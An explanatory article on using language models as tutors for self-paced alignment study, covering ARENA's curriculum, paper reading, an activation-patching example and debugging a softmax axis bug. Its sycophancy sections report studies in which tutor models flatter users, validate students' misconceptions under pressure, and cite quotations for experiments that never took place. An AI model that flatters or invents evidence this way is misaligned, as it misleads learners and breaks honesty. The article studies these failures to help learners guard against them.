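# Language models as tutors in self-paced technical alignment study

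## Self-paced alignment study and where language models entered it

Technical AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of the daily work is running experiments on language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A researcher might trace the internal computation behind a particular answer, or train a small model to misbehave in a known way and then study it. The work calls for Python, PyTorch (a standard code library for neural networks), and some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

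Places on taught courses are scarce. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person bootcamp in London of up to five weeks. It received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, and 26 people finished. The organisers publish the whole curriculum online for free, so people without a place can still study it. A typical self-taught learner reads papers, builds a small transformer (the network design underlying current language models), works through coding exercises that come with tests and solutions, and then tries some short experiments. Since about 2023, learners have been able to use a language model at each of these steps.

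### ARENA's chapters and exercises

In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) gives a solo learner's account of the course and lists five chapters with a total of 33 exercise sets.

| Chapter | Sets | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | 6 | PyTorch, image-recognition networks, optimisers, automatic differentiation, generative models |
| 1. Transformer interpretability | 12 | A transformer from scratch, then methods for working out what its parts compute |
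| 2. Reinforcement learning | 5 | Training by reward, up to the methods that use human feedback to shape chat models |
| 3. Evaluations | 5 | Tests of what models can and will do, agents, and AI control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model in check) |
| 4. Alignment science | 5 | Guided replications of recent studies of misbehaving models |

The last chapter is the newest. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, announced it in *New ARENA material* (February 2026). Each set takes one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In part of that set, learners get a failed experiment and have to explain why it failed.

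An ARENA exercise usually begins as a replication of a published result. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer first reproduces the result in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and organizes the code into short, heavily annotated functions. The writer then turns these functions into exercises that each test one idea. Path patching, for instance, replaces the signal passing between two parts of a model with the signal from a different input and records how the answer changes. Some of its variants are complicated, so the writer chose the simplest as the opening exercise. Difficulties the writer had during the replication tend to become hints. Each section opens with learning objectives and should end with something satisfying, such as a plot, and not only a passed test.

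The learner gets some explanatory text, a function with documented inputs and outputs but no working body, and a test. Anyone who gets stuck can consult the hints and the published solution.

The attention calculation at the heart of a transformer shows how these pieces work together. Attention lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. The model computes a "query" and a "key" vector for every position and turns them into weights:

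A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each vector, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a text of ten tokens, QKᵀ is a ten-by-ten table with a row for each query and a column for each key. Softmax has to run along the rows. A learner who runs it down the columns still gets a ten-by-ten table of plausible numbers and no error message, but the transformer works badly. A test that compares the output with the correct values will catch the mistake, but the learner still has to find the cause.

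Mistakes like this seem to be common. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but often could not picture how the dimensions moved around in a line of code, and blamed this for most of the time spent stuck.

Learners working alone may look at the solutions, but it is hard to know when to do so. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025), a guide by a recent graduate of the bootcamp, recommends that learners write important pieces such as attention themselves. It advises anyone who gets stuck to work out what information is missing, take only that from the solution, and return to the exercise. For logging results to a tracking service, which is useful but conceptually dull, the guide considers copying the solution fine. The exercises are rated for importance and difficulty, and the guide suggests following the importance ratings and mostly ignoring the difficulty ratings.

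### From exercises to research

ARENA's exercises have known answers, unlike research questions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has written a plan, last revised in September 2025, for moving from exercises to research. It covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He considers the field unusually easy to learn alone because there is plenty of teaching material, the work needs only modest computing power, and experiments give quick results.

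His first stage lasts a month at most. The learner codes a simple transformer and learns a few core techniques, mixing papers with code from the start. He associates academic types with the mistake of reading for months before coding. One of his starter exercises is to build a "steering vector" for happiness. The learner has a model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs them through a small model, and subtracts the average internal activity on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the difference to the small model's internal activity while it writes should make its text more cheerful, and a second model can score whether it does.

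In the second stage, which lasts two to four weeks, the learner does a series of projects that take one to five days each and need not be shared. Two hours without learning anything is a signal to change approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. The learner ends each project by spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. The learner then moves gradually into the third stage, working in sprints of one to two weeks, choosing questions more carefully, and producing proper write-ups.

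Nanda bases the order on how quickly a learner gets feedback. Code runs or fails within seconds, but a researcher may need months to find out that a question was not worth asking, so he leaves that kind of judgement until later. He also advises using language models throughout.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* goes further, arguing that the field lacks hands-on research skill, not the knowledge in ARENA's notebooks. It proposes replacing most of the contained exercises with four one-week research sprints after a preparatory week. Whether this argument is right affects what a learner can safely hand to a model. If researchers need to know attention well enough to write it from scratch, a learner who has a model write it misses that practice. If the scarce skill is choosing and interpreting experiments, the loss may be smaller, though it is hard to interpret an experiment without understanding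 its code.

Few solo learners go through the material in order or in full. Kaieda took one set from chapter 0, then three from chapter 1, and had not begun the other chapters. A commenter on the 2025 guide pointed out that the course's twenty days of core content would take twenty weeks at one day a week, a long time to put off a first project. In *deco's quick takes*, deco instead slowed down and added flashcards, videos and extra reading, because finishing a notebook in a day, as the bootcamp does, left the foundations shaky.

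### What the solo learner lacks

In-person ARENA participants attend a morning lecture, then spend six or seven hours a day programming in pairs. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. In an end-of-course survey of 26 people, run by the organisers themselves, participants praised the teaching assistants for going over the mathematics repeatedly, keeping to essentials, and admitting the limits of what they knew. Around ten participants criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and the organisers are considering bookable one-to-one sessions for the hardest days.

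A written hint addresses a difficulty that the exercise writer foresaw, whereas a language model assistant can look at the learner's own code, ask what they think a line does, and discover that the problem began two exercises earlier.

The solo learner also has no partner. The 2025 guide describes this as a serious loss, since a partner often knows the next step when the learner does not, and taking turns at the keyboard makes long days bearable. A learner working alone should expect to get stuck more often and for longer. Solo study has no timetable either. One participant in 2026 told ARENA that the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A language model can plausibly do some of the teaching assistant's work, but it is much less clear that it can provide structure and motivation.

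ARENA expects independent learners to set their own pace and offers them a Slack group with channels for individual topics and for forming study groups. Learners who post questions there have to wait for someone to read them.

### Three kinds of tool

Learners use language models in three ways, which differ in what information reaches the model and in who does the typing.

A chat assistant is a model used through conversation. It has access only to what the learner pastes, uploads or lets it look up. With the faulty softmax above, the learner would paste the function, describe the failed test, read the reply and make the correction by hand. If the cause is in another file, the assistant can't find it unless the learner thinks to include that file.

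Autocomplete in the code editor uses the code around the cursor to suggest the next lines as the learner types. A well-documented empty function is close to an ideal prompt for it, so ARENA's careful documentation of each function makes its exercises easier to complete automatically. Warner warns in *transformer-from-scratch*, a set of exercises on building a transformer, that such tools can probably solve the exercises outright. The answer may appear in grey text before the learner has asked for help or started thinking about the problem.

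A coding agent reads and edits files in the learner's project and runs commands. Given the failed test, it can open the test file, find the softmax line, change it, rerun the test and repeat until it passes. ARENA's public repository holds the solutions alongside the exercises, so an agent working in a full copy may be able to read the official answer.

Many products now combine all three, so the terms describe how a program is being used. The same program may act as an autocomplete one minute and an agent the next.

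Autocomplete tools came before chat assistants. GitHub opened Copilot, the best-known autocomplete tool, to all developers in June 2022, and earlier versions of ARENA advised people to do the exercises without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the considerably more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. For practical purposes, chat assistants became useful for PyTorch questions with GPT-4. ARENA's second course ran from 22 May to 30 June 2023. Language models were weak on specialised interpretability libraries because there were few examples of their use to train on.

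The remedy was to give the model the source itself. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of up to a million tokens, enough for a long paper and a library's code together. By September 2025 Nanda was treating giving the model the source as the normal way to study with one.

Coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a command-line agent, in February and the full version in May. By February 2026 McDougall thought it necessary to explain what ARENA's exercises offer that a paper plus Claude Code does not, and the course's new website had a sidebar for asking a model about the page. In August Kaieda described doing the exercises alongside Claude Code, asking it why an implementation was correct and setting up small experiments to check the answer. Course descriptions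 have lagged behind. The outline in ARENA's (2026) call for applicants, for a bootcamp that began on 5 October, still includes guidance on using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to streamline learning.

It is hard to establish how many alignment learners use each kind of tool. ARENA surveys its participants about confidence, skills and satisfaction, but its report on the May–June 2026 course gives no figure for model use. Agentic coding workflows were among the most requested additions to the curriculum, which suggests interest but doesn't show how participants use models when working on exercises. People who publish accounts of their study are also more likely than most to be enthusiasts. Figures for students in general would be a loose guide, since a survey that counts any use of a chat assistant groups students who ask for an explanation with those who delegate by asking for the finished solution.

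### How trials measure learning

In ARENA's surveys, participants in the 2026 course rated their confidence in building one kind of reinforcement-learning agent at an average of 2.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.6 after it. This large rise is not enough to show how much the course taught them, because the ratings measure confidence and there was no comparable group that did not take it.

A randomised trial includes the missing comparison group. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the assistant, so prior skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely reason.

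The choice of measure matters as much. Aided performance is how well people do while the assistant is available, and an unaided test measures how well they do after researchers take it away. The two can give opposite results. For example, a learner with a coding agent may pass every test for an attention function in ten minutes but be unable to write the function without it the next day. Retention is how much of a skill remains after a delay, such as a week, and researchers measure it with a second unaided test. Two groups that tie on the day of study may score very differently a week later.

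To compare studies that use different tests, researchers convert the gap between groups into an effect size, written d or given in standard deviations (SD):

d = (average of assistant group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose 100 learners take an unaided test, 50 of whom had studied with an assistant. The assistant group averages 56 points and the control group 62, with a standard deviation of 12 in each. The effect size is (56 − 62) / 12 = −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the assistant group did worse than about 69 per cent of the control group.

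With only 50 people in each group, the estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, or from a severe loss to a negligible one. Many education trials are no larger.

Effect sizes also depend on who took the test. The same six points would give d = −1 in a group with half the standard deviation, and people selected for a programme such as ARENA probably differ less from one another than pupils in a school class do. An effect of 0.5 SD among schoolchildren may therefore not be 0.5 SD among people teaching themselves to build transformers, even if the assistant changed both groups' scores by the same number of points.

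## Using a model to understand papers and concepts

Using a chat assistant to help read papers is fairly safe because learners still have to understand the paper themselves, whereas a model can write a finished attention function for them. In some trials, people who asked for explanations did better on unaided tests than people who had the model do the work. However, an explanation may be wrong in ways a beginner can't see, and even a correct one can leave learners believing they understand more than they do.

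### From loading the paper to explaining it back

The learner first puts the paper into the model's context window by uploading the PDF or pasting its text. Nanda advised in September 2025 that learners needn't fix formatting garbled by copying. If the paper comes with code, or the learner plans to reproduce it with a particular library, the learner adds the source code too. Without it, the model may call functions that don't exist. A free tool called repo2txt combines a whole repository into one text file. For people unsure what to load, Nanda shares a folder of prepared context files on mechanistic interpretability and suggests one as the default.

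*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, cites earlier work showing that models lose information from the middle of long inputs. For a question about one function, loading the file that contains it is probably better than loading the entire library.

The learner then asks for a summary and uses it to decide how much attention the paper deserves. Nanda suggests putting minimal effort into most papers and a great deal into a few, with at least one read carefully from start to finish. For papers that only need a skim, the summary and a handful of questions may be enough. For the others, the learner reads the paper itself with the chat open, asking whenever something is confusing.

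The most useful questions have answers that the learner can find in the paper, such as what differed between two experimental conditions or what result would have counted against the main claim. Nanda suggests asking the model for supporting quotations and checking that they are real, or asking another model to harshly criticize the answer's inaccuracies. He says he often skips these checks because the best reasoning models are now fairly reliable, but he is much better placed than a beginner to notice their mistakes.

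Finally, the learner puts the paper aside, explains the idea in their own words and asks the model for criticism. Nanda wants people to do this after every paper and every new concept. His key exercise for the first month uses a long review of interpretability techniques by Ferrando and colleagues. The learner gives the model the review, describes each core technique, asks for feedback, and revises until the description is right. This step reveals gaps in the learner's understanding because they have to explain the idea unaided before seeing the model's version.

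Nanda also recommends getting more than one answer. Google's AI Studio has a compare mode that shows two replies side by side, and he always keeps it on. He gives one model's reply to another model, asks for the reply's strengths and weaknesses, and has the second model merge the two replies. If both models made a point independently, he thinks it is unlikely to be made up.

He suggests that learners who prefer questions to explanations have the model teach by the Socratic method, and thinks most people can write a better instruction for this than the official "study mode" in commercial products. *Learning with LLMs*, an essay by a teacher, makes this more plausible by describing these modes as mostly different starting instructions that tell the model to ask leading questions, break topics into steps and check understanding. A learner can write similar instructions and add what a general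 product leaves out, such as which ARENA sets they have finished.

The models Nanda recommended in September 2025 are all out of date, as he predicted they soon would be. He suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, or GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, ideally through a subscription of about $20 a month. By the spring of 2026, Imran and Solanky were testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), a study of 106 models published that October, included GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Preferences between brands are probably out of date too. A researcher Nanda had mentored preferred Gemini for learning because its explanations were simple and wordy, and found GPT-5 confusingly terse, but those were traits of particular versions.

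### A worked example: activation patching

Activation patching is one of the techniques Nanda expects beginners to be able to explain. It tests whether a part of a model carries the information behind a particular answer. Suppose a small model's prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". A corrupted version of the prompt has Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer.

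The learner measures the model's preference with the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score that the model assigns to a possible next token. The difference is 3 on the clean prompt, so the model favours Mary, and −1 on the corrupted prompt, a mild preference for John. The learner then reruns the corrupted prompt, but replaces the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) with that head's output on the clean prompt. The logit difference rises to 2.

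recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The learner writes this up from memory, concludes that the head "does 75% of the work", and asks the model for feedback.

A flattering reply would confirm the arithmetic, praise the explanation's clarity and perhaps add that the head must be central to the task. A learner who checks the numbers in that reply will find nothing wrong, because the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is in the phrase "does 75% of the work", which the reply repeats or leaves uncorrected.

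Good criticism addresses that phrase directly. The 0.75 measures how much of the output is recovered when the learner restores one head and leaves everything else corrupted. It isn't that head's share of the task, and the figures for different heads need not add up to one. Suppose an early head marks which name has appeared twice, and a later head uses that mark to make the other name more likely. Restoring either head might recover 75 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent, because both experiments measure the same signal at different points.

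The learner has also run the experiment in only one direction. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the head is enough to restore the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on the head, the learner has to put the corrupted activation into the clean run. If other heads compensate, the logit difference might fall only from 3 to 2.6, which is 10 per cent of the possible drop of 4. The same head would then score 10 per cent on this test after scoring 75 per cent on the first.

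The recovered share also depends on the scale and the corrupted prompt. If the model were choosing only between the two names, logit differences of −1, 2 and 3 would correspond to probabilities of about 27, 88 and 95 per cent for "Mary". On the probability scale, the recovered share is roughly 90 per cent. Both prompts call for a name as the next word, so a head that only helps the model predict that a name comes next would score zero, however important it is. A single pair of prompts also may not be typical.

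The learner could say more carefully that, on this pair of prompts, restoring this head's clean output in the corrupted run recovers 75 per cent of the logit difference. The learner can check this by patching every other head in the same way with a short loop. If the recovered shares sum to well over one, the original claim can't be right.

### Getting criticism instead of agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise what the user appears to believe. Nanda thinks this makes models bad at giving critical feedback. He suggests pretending that someone else wrote the user's explanation, so that the model can please the user by criticizing it. One of his suggested openings is "I saw someone claiming this, but it seems pretty dumb to me." In another, the user says a friend has asked for brutal honesty and will be offended by anything less.

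Some evidence supports the idea behind this trick, though little tests it directly. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and first-person framing increased it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work finding that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion was enough to shift the answer and that the user's stated expertise made almost no difference, so describing oneself as a beginner who needs correcting may not help much.

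Parikh's study suggests that wording still affects how readily the newest models agree with users. He asked each model about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no". Newer models in most families resist a user who seeks agreement with "right?". But when the user said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Ending with "maybe?" produced about 27 points more agreement than "right?". These were matters of preference with no correct answer, so the effect may not be the same size for technical claims.

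Still, *Learning with LLMs* recommends that students write "My understanding is: ... Is that correct?", which gives the user's view before asking about it, much as Parikh's settled user did. With the patching result, the learner could first ask what a recovered share of 0.75 establishes, without offering a view, and compare the reply with their own written explanation. A new chat is sensible when they submit that explanation, because *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students defer to a model's feedback without noticing that it depends on their own earlier answers.

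A learner who presents their explanation as someone else's may also get undeserved criticism. *EduWild* (2026), a catalogue of teaching chatbots' failures, includes both affirming incorrect answers and marking correct ones wrong, as when a chatbot rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. To check for this, the learner can submit an explanation known to be correct, such as a paraphrase of a textbook, with the same hostile framing. If the review is equally harsh, the harshness is weak evidence that the learner's own explanation is flawed.

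Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how often models with the relevant knowledge give in to a mistaken student. They used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six subjects, including mathematics and computer science. In each scripted dialogue, the student states a common misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor's second reply is scored. Each model validated the misconception in about 14 per cent of cases, but under different kinds of pressure.

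| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the mistake with advanced but irrelevant jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites their notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleads not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

In computer science, the subject closest to ARENA's exercises, GPT-5.2 gave in to only 1.6 per cent of attempts to sway it with jargon, but to 19.8 per cent of attempts that used pleading.

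These rates may be too low. The two models also acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The judges disagreed on 530 replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed these by hand and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10. If the same proportion held across all the passed replies, the true rate would be about 23 per cent, although the sample is small and the reviewers were not independent. All the misconceptions came from introductory material, which models have seen corrected many times. Mistaken readings of patching experiments are much rarer in their training data, which could make the problem worse. The study did not test whether students came away believing the misconceptions.

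Smaller models seem to be more easily swayed by a student's suggestions. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a student's mention of an answer changed GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by up to 15 per cent, raising it if the student was right and lowering it if not. The effect was smaller in more capable models.

### How accurately models answer questions about papers

Imran and Solanky's benchmark comes closest to measuring what a learner does with a loaded paper. It contains 6,211 questions about 494 papers in eight fields, including machine learning. Some questions are about a single fact or the meaning of a passage. Others require evidence from distant sections, and some contain a false premise, such as a placebo group in a study that had none. In the published comparison, eight models each answered the same 100 questions with a paper loaded, quoting passages to support their claims. Software then searched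 for each quotation in the paper's text, allowing for PDF extraction errors.

| Measure | Lowest of eight models | Highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Quotations that appear in the paper | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| Required sections cited, all questions | 63.6% | 95.5% |
| Required sections cited, questions spanning distant sections | 54.2% | 95.8% |
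| False-premise questions answered without a made-up quotation | 47.8% | 87.0% |

The facts were nearly always right by this measure, but between 15 and 30 per cent of the quotations did not match the paper. Some of those may be loose paraphrases inside quotation marks. Learners can check a quotation by searching the PDF for its words. The false-premise questions reveal a more serious risk, because a learner who has misread a paper will ask this kind of question. If they ask what happened when the researchers patched the earlier layers, some models will quote evidence even if no such experiment took place.

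The factual scores look inflated. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and the expected answers, and a Gemini model graded the replies, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a perfect 5. The researchers, who work at the company Khoj, acknowledge that a grader may favour its own family of models. The false-premise percentages all match whole numbers of questions out of 23, so one question probably moves a score by more than four points. Machine learning was among the hardest fields, but it can't have had many of the 100 questions, which were spread across several fields. The comparison does show that the expensive option isn't always safer, since GPT-4.1, an older and faster model, tied for the best score on the false-premise questions and beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

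*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how accurately seven models could extract measurements from papers on calcium binding. The best three averaged 92.6 per cent accuracy and the others 86.4, but on one difficult paper the average across models was 75.5 per cent. Models also returned extra results that the researchers could not match to their reference data. Some papers reported different values in the text and the tables, and two existed only as scanned images, in which text recognition had corrupted the exponents. Few alignment papers are scans, but an equation copied from a PDF can also lose its superscripts, so it helps to check the formulas before asking a model about them.

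*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts reading cancer research. According to a GPT-5 grader, the models' long answers overlapped with the experts' answers about as much as the experts' overlapped with each other. But when asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to raise the same ones as each other, while the experts generally raised different and complementary ones. This weakens Nanda's rule that a point made by two models is probably sound, at least for judgements about what a paper proves, because the models may miss the same problems. The rule should still work reasonably well for facts about a paper in the models' context, since two models are unlikely to invent the same fake quotation.

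### Errors that a beginner cannot see

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 study of model-written feedback on statistics exams, sorts errors by how easily students can spot them. In one case, the feedback on a question about dog and cat ownership mentioned birds and fish, which were not in the question. An error like that wastes time, but most students will notice it. In eight cases, the feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with a nominal one, whose categories do not. The explanations were convincing, and a student who believed one would carry the wrong concept into later work. The study is mainly concerned with this second kind of error, which is harder to spot.

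Beginners are the least able to catch a model's errors. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) notes that computer science students who are already confused have the most trouble detecting them. A confused learner can't tell whether an explanation doesn't make sense because it is wrong or because they have missed something.

Well-written explanations make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the concern that learners take fluency as a sign of correctness. Fluency can mislead even when the explanation is right, since following a clear argument feels much like being able to produce it. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research on memory for the claim that fluent help can inflate a learner's confidence. This happened to the learner who read a clear account of activation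 patching and then wrote "does 75% of the work". The misunderstanding became visible only in the learner's writing.

A learner can also check a claim without relying on any model's judgement. In mechanistic interpretability, this often means running a small experiment, which is one reason to alternate between reading and coding. Claims in conceptual papers, such as those about how a model might come to deceive its developers, are harder to check because there may be no experiment to run, leaving only the text and other people to consult.

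### Tutors built for alignment topics

Choosing the right material to give a model takes some knowledge of the field, and several projects have tried to do it for the learner. An early prototype chatbot answered questions about AI safety from a dataset of alignment literature and cited its sources, with a warning that the answers might still be inaccurate. A reader later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether other tools had overtaken it.

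A 2024 post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment writing appears, proposed tutor bots for single topics. Its author, whose favourite use of language models was tutoring, planned to give each bot preloaded context, a helpful system prompt and more focused testing than a general assistant gets. The author also polled readers on which subjects they wanted. The suggestions included agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents), natural latents (a proposed account of how different minds arrive at the same concepts) and general arguments about existential risk from AI.

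LessWrong released a more general tool. *Seeking Beta Users for LessWrong-Integrated LLM Chat* announced a Claude chat window on the site that automatically pulled in posts and comments related to the user's question. According to the announcement, which was up by mid-September 2024, the chat grew out of an experiment by a few members of the site's team over the previous couple of months. The announcement does not mention the poll, so the chat may have developed separately. The chat ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made only one search per conversation, so users had to start a new chat for each question. Only people who asked for access, including Nanda, received it, because the team was paying for the model and had not settled on a way to charge. People mainly wanted it to find earlier work, though a few wanted explanations of machine learning or mathematical posts.

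LessWrong also tried automatic glossaries, described in *JargonBot Beta Test*. A model picks out terms that readers may not know and drafts explanations, but by default readers see only those that the post's author has approved or edited. This lets someone who knows the subject catch errors that a beginner would miss. One of the site's developers has described a more ambitious version, in which an author publishes a short essay with a large body of context for a model, reads the conversations that readers have with it, and adjusts the context where those conversations go wrong.

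Most of the 2024 proposal is now easy to assemble. Nanda's context files provide preloaded context for one field, a system prompt takes a few minutes to write, and ARENA's website has a sidebar for questions about the page. The focused testing is harder to replace, since a beginner can't test whether a tutor is right about natural latents. The LessWrong chat announcement included a request for users' impressions but no measure of whether anyone learned more.

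### Motivation, and knowing what to ask

Shawn Hu makes the optimistic case in *Learning math with LLMs*, claiming that chat assistants have made it tremendously easier for a sufficiently motivated person to gain expertise in a new subject, particularly in mathematics and science. He compares them to the private tutors of aristocratic families, whose main drawback was their scarcity. A model doesn't get impatient, produces as many examples as the learner asks for, and can connect distant topics. The learner can also skim the parts they already know, which would be rude with a human teacher.

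*Learning with LLMs* describes learning as a bootstrapping problem, because asking good questions requires some knowledge of the subject. Often a student's main obstacle is not knowing what to ask. A teacher can step in when a student has been silent for two minutes, whereas an assistant waits for a question. A teacher also already knows which topics the class has covered, while the student has to tell the model. Students who can work out what they don't know will probably do well anyway, and the author worries about the others.

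Hu sees the same problem as a reason for optimism. A newcomer may have a clear idea but not know the term for it, and a search engine is little help there. A model will try to answer even a badly worded question and may supply the missing term. *Learning with LLMs* partly agrees, hoping that stuck students will ask a nonjudgmental assistant the questions they would otherwise keep to themselves. The two essays differ mainly over how many learners will start asking.

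Few schoolchildren seem to ask an AI tutor questions or reason with it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, in 18 middle schools. Only 14.5 per cent of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Those pupils were in daily remedial sessions that they had presumably not chosen. Adults who study transformers in the evenings are much closer to the motivated learners Hu has in mind.

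Learners can still run into the bootstrapping problem. Someone who has never heard of patching in the reverse direction won't ask about it, and seeing the figure of 0.75 won't lead them to. ARENA's exercises help because each section has stated objectives and the sets come in order. Hu himself lists laying out a whole path of inquiry among the things human experts still do better than models, and a learner reading papers alone has no such path. *Learning with LLMs* suggests asking the model which questions to use to test one's own understanding. This is a reasonable start, but it depends on the model being able to identify where beginners go wrong.

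Hu concedes that having a helpful model may remove the incentive to learn to ask good questions. He thinks adults who already know something about their subject can manage this and the risk of errors. But his evidence is largely his own experience, and he acknowledges that there are few clear examples of people who have given themselves a world-class education with language models. He says this is because learning something big takes sustained motivation, which the models do not provide, and he thinks schools and other social obligations still have a role in providing it.

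## Using a model to debug exercises

When an ARENA test fails, the learner knows that a function is wrong but often not where. Many ordinary programming mistakes produce an error message with a line number. But machine learning code is mostly arithmetic on tensors (grids of numbers with one or more axes), and PyTorch runs the wrong arithmetic without an error as long as the shapes are compatible.

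Transposing a table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) swaps its rows and columns and gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Reshaping the same table into three rows of two gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). Both results have three rows and two columns, so a learner who uses one operation in place of the other sees no error.

Tensors whose shapes don't match can also combine without an error. Suppose a model's 32 predictions form a column, 32 by 1, while the 32 correct answers are a plain list. Subtracting the answers from the predictions produces a 32-by-32 table of every prediction minus every answer, because PyTorch stretches both to fit. Averaging the squares still gives a single, believable number. Training on it pushes every prediction towards the average answer, and the learner may spend hours adjusting other settings before suspecting the subtraction.

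Kaieda, who got stuck on shapes more often than on mathematics, recommends that learners practise saying in words what each axis of a tensor stands for at every line of code before they start the transformer chapter. For a tensor labelled (batch, seq, d_model), the axes are the texts being processed together, the positions in each text, and the numbers that describe each position.

### A softmax along the wrong axis

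Suppose a text has two tokens and the attention scores are [[2, 0], [1, 3]], with queries as rows and keys as columns. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total along the chosen axis, so the results along that axis sum to one. Applying it over the keys turns the first row into e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.881 and 0.119. The faulty version applies it over the queries, down the columns.

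| | Scores | Softmax over keys (correct) | Row sum | Softmax over queries (faulty) | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 | 1 | 0.731, 0.047 | 0.778 |
| Query 2 | 1, 3 | 0.119, 0.881 | 1 | 0.269, 0.953 | 1.222 |

The code doesn't crash, and the shape is right because softmax never changes a table's shape. A heatmap of the weights wouldn't help much, since each token attends mostly to itself in both versions. The whole table also sums to 2 either way.

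The error shows up in the next step, when the model uses the weights to average information from the two positions. If the tokens carry the values 10 and 20, the correct weights give 11.2 and 18.8. The faulty weights give 8.3 and 21.7, which can't be averages of 10 and 20 because they lie outside that range.

In a working transformer, the scores usually have four axes, one each for the text, the attention head, the query and the key. The correct code applies softmax to the last axis (`dim=-1` in PyTorch), while the faulty code applies it to the one before (`dim=-2`), so the two versions differ by a single digit.

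### From a question to the fix

A model can help a learner fix a bug by giving graded hints, which progress from a question to the full solution. The learner stops at the first hint that works.

The model starts by asking which numbers in the attention table should sum to one, and why. To answer, the learner has to remember that each row shows how one query's attention is divided among the keys, so each row should sum to one. A learner who can answer may find the bug straight away. Otherwise, they have a gap in their understanding of attention, and rereading the explanation will help them more than staring at the code.

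If they don't, the model suggests a check, such as printing the sum of each row. The learner sees 0.778 and 1.222 instead of 1, so they know the weights are already wrong before they are multiplied by the values. The learner practices narrowing down a fault by choosing a quantity whose correct value is known in advance. They get more from this if the model first asks what they would print.

This skill is essential for research code, which comes without tests like ARENA's. In *Using LLMs Well*, a page of advice for data science students, Eubank points out that nobody knows the right answer to a new analysis beforehand, so confidence in the result has to come from confidence in the code. He recommends testing code on toy examples with known answers, and the two-token table is one such example.

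The learner also needs to notice what a check can miss. Suppose the softmax axis were right but the learner had swapped queries and keys when computing the scores. The score table would be [[2, 1], [0, 3]], and softmax would give (0.731, 0.269) and (0.047, 0.953). Both rows sum to one, but the weights are wrong. Testing with two queries and three keys would expose the swap, because the table would be three by two instead of two by three.

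When the check hasn't led the learner to the cause, the model points to the faulty line without explaining the error. The learner no longer has to search for the line but still has to work out which axis is which, the reasoning about shapes that Kaieda found hardest.

The corrected line comes last. A learner who asks for it at the start gets the same one-digit fix and passes the same test, but hasn't recalled what the weights mean, chosen a check or read the axes. That missed practice will matter when the mistake returns in another form. For instance, a softmax meant to turn a model's final scores into probabilities over the vocabulary can run over positions in the text instead, with no test to catch it.

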